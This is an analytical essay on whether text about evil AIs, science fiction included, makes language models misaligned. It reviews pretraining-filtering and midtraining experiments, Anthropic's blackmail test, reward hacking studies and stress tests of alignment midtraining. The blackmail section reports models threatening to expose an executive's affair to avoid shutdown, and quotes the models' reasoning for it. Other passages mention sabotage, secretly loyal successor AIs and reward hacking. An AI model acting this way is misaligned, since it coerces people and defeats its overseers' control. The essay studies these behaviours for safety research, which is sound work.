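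If training on text about villains is enough to corrupt a model, models trained on a larger share of such text should show more misaligned behaviour, even after post-training. If the persona account is right, the finished assistants should behave much alike, but those trained on more text about villains might become misaligned more easily when fine-tuned on insecure code. If Li and colleagues' result extends to villains, those same models should also be easier to correct afterwards.

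Researchers could train another set of models on stories with the same number of villains but vary how the villains are portrayed. The villains would prosper in some training sets and suffer for what they did in others, as in Bandura's films. They would also resemble a helpful assistant in some sets and a warlord in others. This would test the worry about glamorized cruelty more directly than most of the research on people has.

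A small version of this experiment is feasible. Li and colleagues trained each of their models within 12 hours on 16 processors, so training six mixtures twice each would take at most about 2,300 processor-hours. Measuring a rare effect would be harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,500 conversations with each of two models. Running those conversations takes little compute, but two models trained on identical text from different random starting points might also differ by that much, so each mixture would need several training runs.

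## Do stories about evil machines make language models misbehave?

Developers tell a language model that it is an AI, so it shares a role with the AIs in science fiction that it doesn't share with fictional swindlers or warlords. Many of these fictional AIs turn on the people they work for. If a model's training text mostly describes AIs behaving badly, the model may learn to expect an AI to behave badly, and then act that way when told it is one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, after *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post by the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner.

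Language models can pick up conduct from descriptions of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". The model then answered in German when a prompt told it that it was Latent's AI. Something similar happened by accident during the training of Claude 4, which sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from transcripts that Anthropic had published in its safety research, though these were research material rather than fiction.

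Turner also suspects that online predictions may have caused models to misbehave, because models misbehave in so many of the ways people predicted. But Turner accepts that the forecasters may have been right, or that researchers may notice only the misconduct they expect. The forecasters had a reason unrelated to stories to expect models to resist being shut down, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Turner told Transformer that the idea that predictions cause misbehaviour was still "pretty hypothetical", though the mechanism was probably real.

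### Changing what a model learns about AI

The most direct test is *Alignment Pretraining*, which trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a shorter stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens that included better-quality text. Training one model took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the team could do only one run of each kind.

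One model trained on ordinary text. For another, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text. Other models trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one set and well in the other. The documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots, and made up about 1% of the text.

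The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor share its developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each question. The team held out the other 1,503 questions and wrote no documents for them.

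The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
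| Bad AIs added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad AIs added in the last 1% of training | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AIs added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Good AIs added in the last 1% of training | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that what people ordinarily write about AI makes models misbehave more. Its rate of misbehavior was 14 points lower than the ordinary model's on one set of questions and 18 points lower on the other. But the filter removed news, technical papers and safety research as well as fiction, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

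The ordinary model's 45% also needs some care, because a model that guessed would score 50%. The team asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50% too, and the ordinary model had the strongest bias toward one position. On most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model at the top of that range could be picking it regardless of content in a fifth of cases. If it otherwise chose as the filtered model did, it would score

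$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 31\% \approx 35\%$$

Position bias of that size would explain about 4 of the 14 points, so most of the gap is probably real. But the model chose the misaligned action less than half the time, so it had not learned that AIs are usually evil.

Filtering also had a drawback. On a separate personality questionnaire, the filtered model scored higher than the ordinary one on dark traits such as narcissism. The team thinks the filtered model had learned too little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

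### Why good examples did more than bad ones

If models simply imitated the average AI in their training text, good and bad documents should have had effects of similar size. Suppose ordinary text contains 100 relevant passages, and an AI behaves badly in 45 of them. Adding 400 good passages would lower the share to 45/500, or 9%, which matches the result. Adding 400 bad passages should raise it to 445/500, or 89%. But the model trained on bad documents reached only 51%, though it had about as many of them as the other model had good ones, and its rate on the held-out questions didn't rise at all.

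Bad documents had a much larger effect when they came late. Adding them only in midtraining raised the misalignment rate on held-out questions from 40% to 60%, and adding them in the last 1% of training raised it to 68%. These increases suggest that bad documents teach a model something general. But the model trained on them throughout had a lower misalignment rate than the model that saw them only in midtraining, even though it saw the same bad documents in midtraining and ten times as many in pretraining. Its rate fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on bad documents. The researchers could not explain this.

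The model given bad documents throughout did better after post-training than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. The researchers compare this to the 4chan experiment, where some toxic text made models easier to correct. The models given the bad documents late remained worse than the ordinary one.

Science fiction is scattered across the web, and developers don't normally hold it back until the end of training. The model trained on bad documents throughout is therefore the closest match to the original worry, and its results support that worry the least. But there was only one such model, and the paper's margins of error reflect changes in how the questions were worded, not differences between training runs.

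The post-training was also basic. It lacked the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) now standard at leading companies, and its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests, not scheming AIs. OLMo 2, an openly available model of about the same size from another developer, scored 8% with the same instruction and without any of these documents. Good post-training may therefore achieve as much as good pretraining text, although the two models differ in many other ways.

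### Huckleberry Finn's AI companion

The same team also tried using fiction to improve a model, but it worked poorly. They added two collections of stories to midtraining on filtered text. One contained 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to feature a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being known only by a special symbol, which let the model learn a new character without existing associations.

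Both collections did much worse than the documents about high-stakes choices. When the model was told in a prompt that it was the being with the symbol, it chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. But the filtering had also lowered that rate in other models, so the stories may not have caused the drop.

These results don't show that fiction has little influence. The more successful documents also included fiction, and they described situations much like those in the test. A story about a friendly AI on a Mississippi raft, by contrast, presumably doesn't show the AI deciding whether to deceive its developers. Much of the text in such stories was also about scenery and other characters. The researchers suggest that their small models may not have been able to generalize from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice.

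### The blackmail test

The claim that science fiction causes misconduct became news because of an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario. An AI monitors email at a fictional company, where an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down. It finds evidence that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

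The researchers designed the scenario to put the models under pressure, and Anthropic says it has not seen such blackmail in real use. The percentages therefore measure how the models behaved in that scenario, not how often they would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They settled on a gap in the safety training as the explanation, after also considering whether that training had rewarded this conduct by accident or whether other training, such as practice at technical tasks, had encouraged it. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations that gave no practice at using tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on pretraining, treating the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continuing it with what an AI in such a story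 would be likely to do.

In a different test, where the AI had a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name. This fits the idea that safety training had linked good conduct to the character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name, and the result doesn't show where the other characters' conduct came from.

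The team then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave. They took a model that had been through only pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. After some ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

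A much larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories of good AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories seem to have helped, since misconduct on the tests fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 when the team added about 12,000 of them to its earlier documents. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and their narrators described how the AI thought and felt as it set boundaries or handled criticism. The researchers aren't sure that this was necessary, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

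Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a benefit from training on 14 million tokens of fiction, while *Alignment Pretraining* found little from 881 million tokens of rewritten classics. The difference could come from the stories, since Anthropic's were about AIs acting on a particular set of principles. But Anthropic also used larger models and different tests, and trained on the stories after pretraining instead of mixing them into a much larger body of text.

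### Was science fiction the source?

Anthropic's claim grew stronger as it spread. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. The company said on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This category is broader than science fiction and could include news and safety research. Headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) then narrowed the claim to stories again.

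There is fairly good evidence that the blackmail began in pretraining. The model that blackmailed in 65% of cases had been through pretraining and a little ordinary chat training, but none of the later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the study, also reports that a scaled-down version of the company's post-training only slightly reduced the misconduct.

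But both that scaled-down version and the reinforcement learning in the longer study focused on safety training, so neither could show whether training on coding and other technical tasks makes a model more willing to blackmail. The experiments are therefore better evidence that safety training didn't accidentally reward misbehavior than that other training had no harmful effect.

Pretraining text also contains far more than science fiction, and the team did not remove science fiction, or any other kind of text, and train the model again. The main evidence that science fiction is to blame is that stories about good AIs helped, but a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The team's most efficient remedy was 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Averaged over three tests, including one for blackmail, this worked as well as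 85 million tokens of training on scenarios like those in the tests, but that doesn't show that a lack of such conversations caused the blackmail.

The blackmail plot also appears in stories about people. People blackmail each other in thrillers and in the news, and an executive with a secret affair is a standard target. A model could have learned from these stories, rather than from ones about machines, what usually happens when someone with compromising information is about to lose everything.

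The model may not have needed a story to act this way. Kutasov and colleagues published an example of the models' reasoning in which the AI has the goal of serving American interests. It writes that a shutdown would end its ability to do so, and that the affair gives it the most effective way to prevent this. What a model writes isn't a reliable record of why it acts, but this reasoning follows from the assigned goal and would make sense to someone who had never come across a story about an evil machine.

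Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, but that doesn't settle the question. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in less similar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. The Next Web describes the remedy as stories in which fictional AIs face the same kind of trap and choose differently. This mixes up two methods, because the stories did not resemble the test as the practice scenarios did.

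Science fiction could easily have contributed, because it includes many stories about AIs that resist being switched off, and the scenario closely resembles them. But the study establishes only that the blackmail came from pretraining and that the safety training of the time didn't correct it.

### Does the influence last?

The main published objection to the hypothesis is that later training matters more than pretraining text. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. Even its unintended faults, such as flattery, usually come from what post-training rewarded. The project has an interest in the answer, because it published *AI 2027*, a scenario about misaligned AI that critics said could help cause what it warned of. (*Alignment Pretraining*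 based the question about the AI's successor on a passage from it.)

The project describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Researchers trained Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude often did this, and Claude then did it more. The rate dropped steeply after almost every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour. The project also argues that such documents have much more influence when used for fine-tuning than in the middle of pretraining. The results for late and scattered documents in *Alignment Pretraining* support this.

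The argument is strongest for situations that post-training covers. The blackmail test was not one of them, and Kutasov and colleagues would expect pretraining to matter most there. A model can behave well in many other conversations without learning what to do with Kyle's email.

Experiments with good documents also suggest that their influence is fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on 190 million tokens about clerks who assign trading runs to ships' crews according to an invented charter. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples instead favoured the lower price over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the 13% model still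 endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too, even though it used only cases where the charter and the price favored the same choice. In one version, a model trained on the charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than one that wasn't. When models wrote out their reasoning, they sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheaper crew anyway.

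OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also followed up on *Alignment Pretraining*. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Where the documents did help, those about misaligned AIs mostly helped as much as those about aligned ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models copy whichever kind of AI their training documents describe. Perhaps either kind of document helps a model distinguish good conduct from bad, and later training then favours the good.

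Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may be compatible, because their reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless conduct, which supported the documents' effect, whereas Baines and colleagues added conflicting examples. If this explains the difference, safety training should mostly override what a model learned from stories about evil machines, except in situations the training doesn't cover.

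### Fiction, fact and the AI's role

Neither *Alignment Pretraining* nor *Teaching Claude Why* separates the effects of fiction and non-fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out both together, and the documents it added were also a mix of the two. The best result in *Teaching Claude Why* came from a mixture too. Its run on stories alone shows that fiction can help, but not that it works better than an essay with the same content. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, substantially reduced misconduct in similar tests by using documents that discuss the rules a model should follow. So non-fiction can also have a large effect, and a safety researcher's forecast of a deceptive AI may influence a model as much as a film about one.

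The studies also don't separate the effect of a character being an AI from the effect of what the character does. If training on a story about a scheming computer makes a model scheme, the reason may be that the character is an AI, or just that the story shows scheming. Stories about humans can also change a model's behavior. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, helpful human characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work, though they never said so. After training on these stories, the assistant was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, an influence that would remain even if every fictional robot were removed from the training data.

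The assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it. HAL is a polite and competent assistant before he starts killing the crew, so he might influence a model more than the Terminator, which isn't polite or an assistant. Nobody has tested this with fictional machines.

An experiment could separate these influences by using four versions of the same events, in which either an AI or a human employee blackmails someone to keep a job, told as either a short story or a news report. If only the role matters, only the two versions with an AI should make a model behave worse. If fiction has an added effect, the short stories should do more harm than the news reports. Researchers would need to test each version both mixed thinly into pretraining and added at the end, because timing made a large difference in *Alignment Pretraining*.

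The simplest way to test whether the web's existing science fiction contributes to misalignment would be to repeat the filtering but remove only the fiction. If the misalignment rate again fell from 45% to about 31%, Anthropic's explanation would be much more plausible. If the rate barely changed, the cause would more likely be factual writing about AI, including research papers and news reports that warn about misalignment.

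Developers can add good examples before this question is settled, and doing so worked better than filtering in the one study that compared them. Transformer describes another option, which is to keep stories about harmful AIs but label them as bad during pretraining, so that a model learns what such an AI does without treating it as an example to follow. Asking novelists to write fewer evil robots would achieve much less, because the old stories would still exist and a single new one is "a drop in the ocean", according to AI Futures Project.
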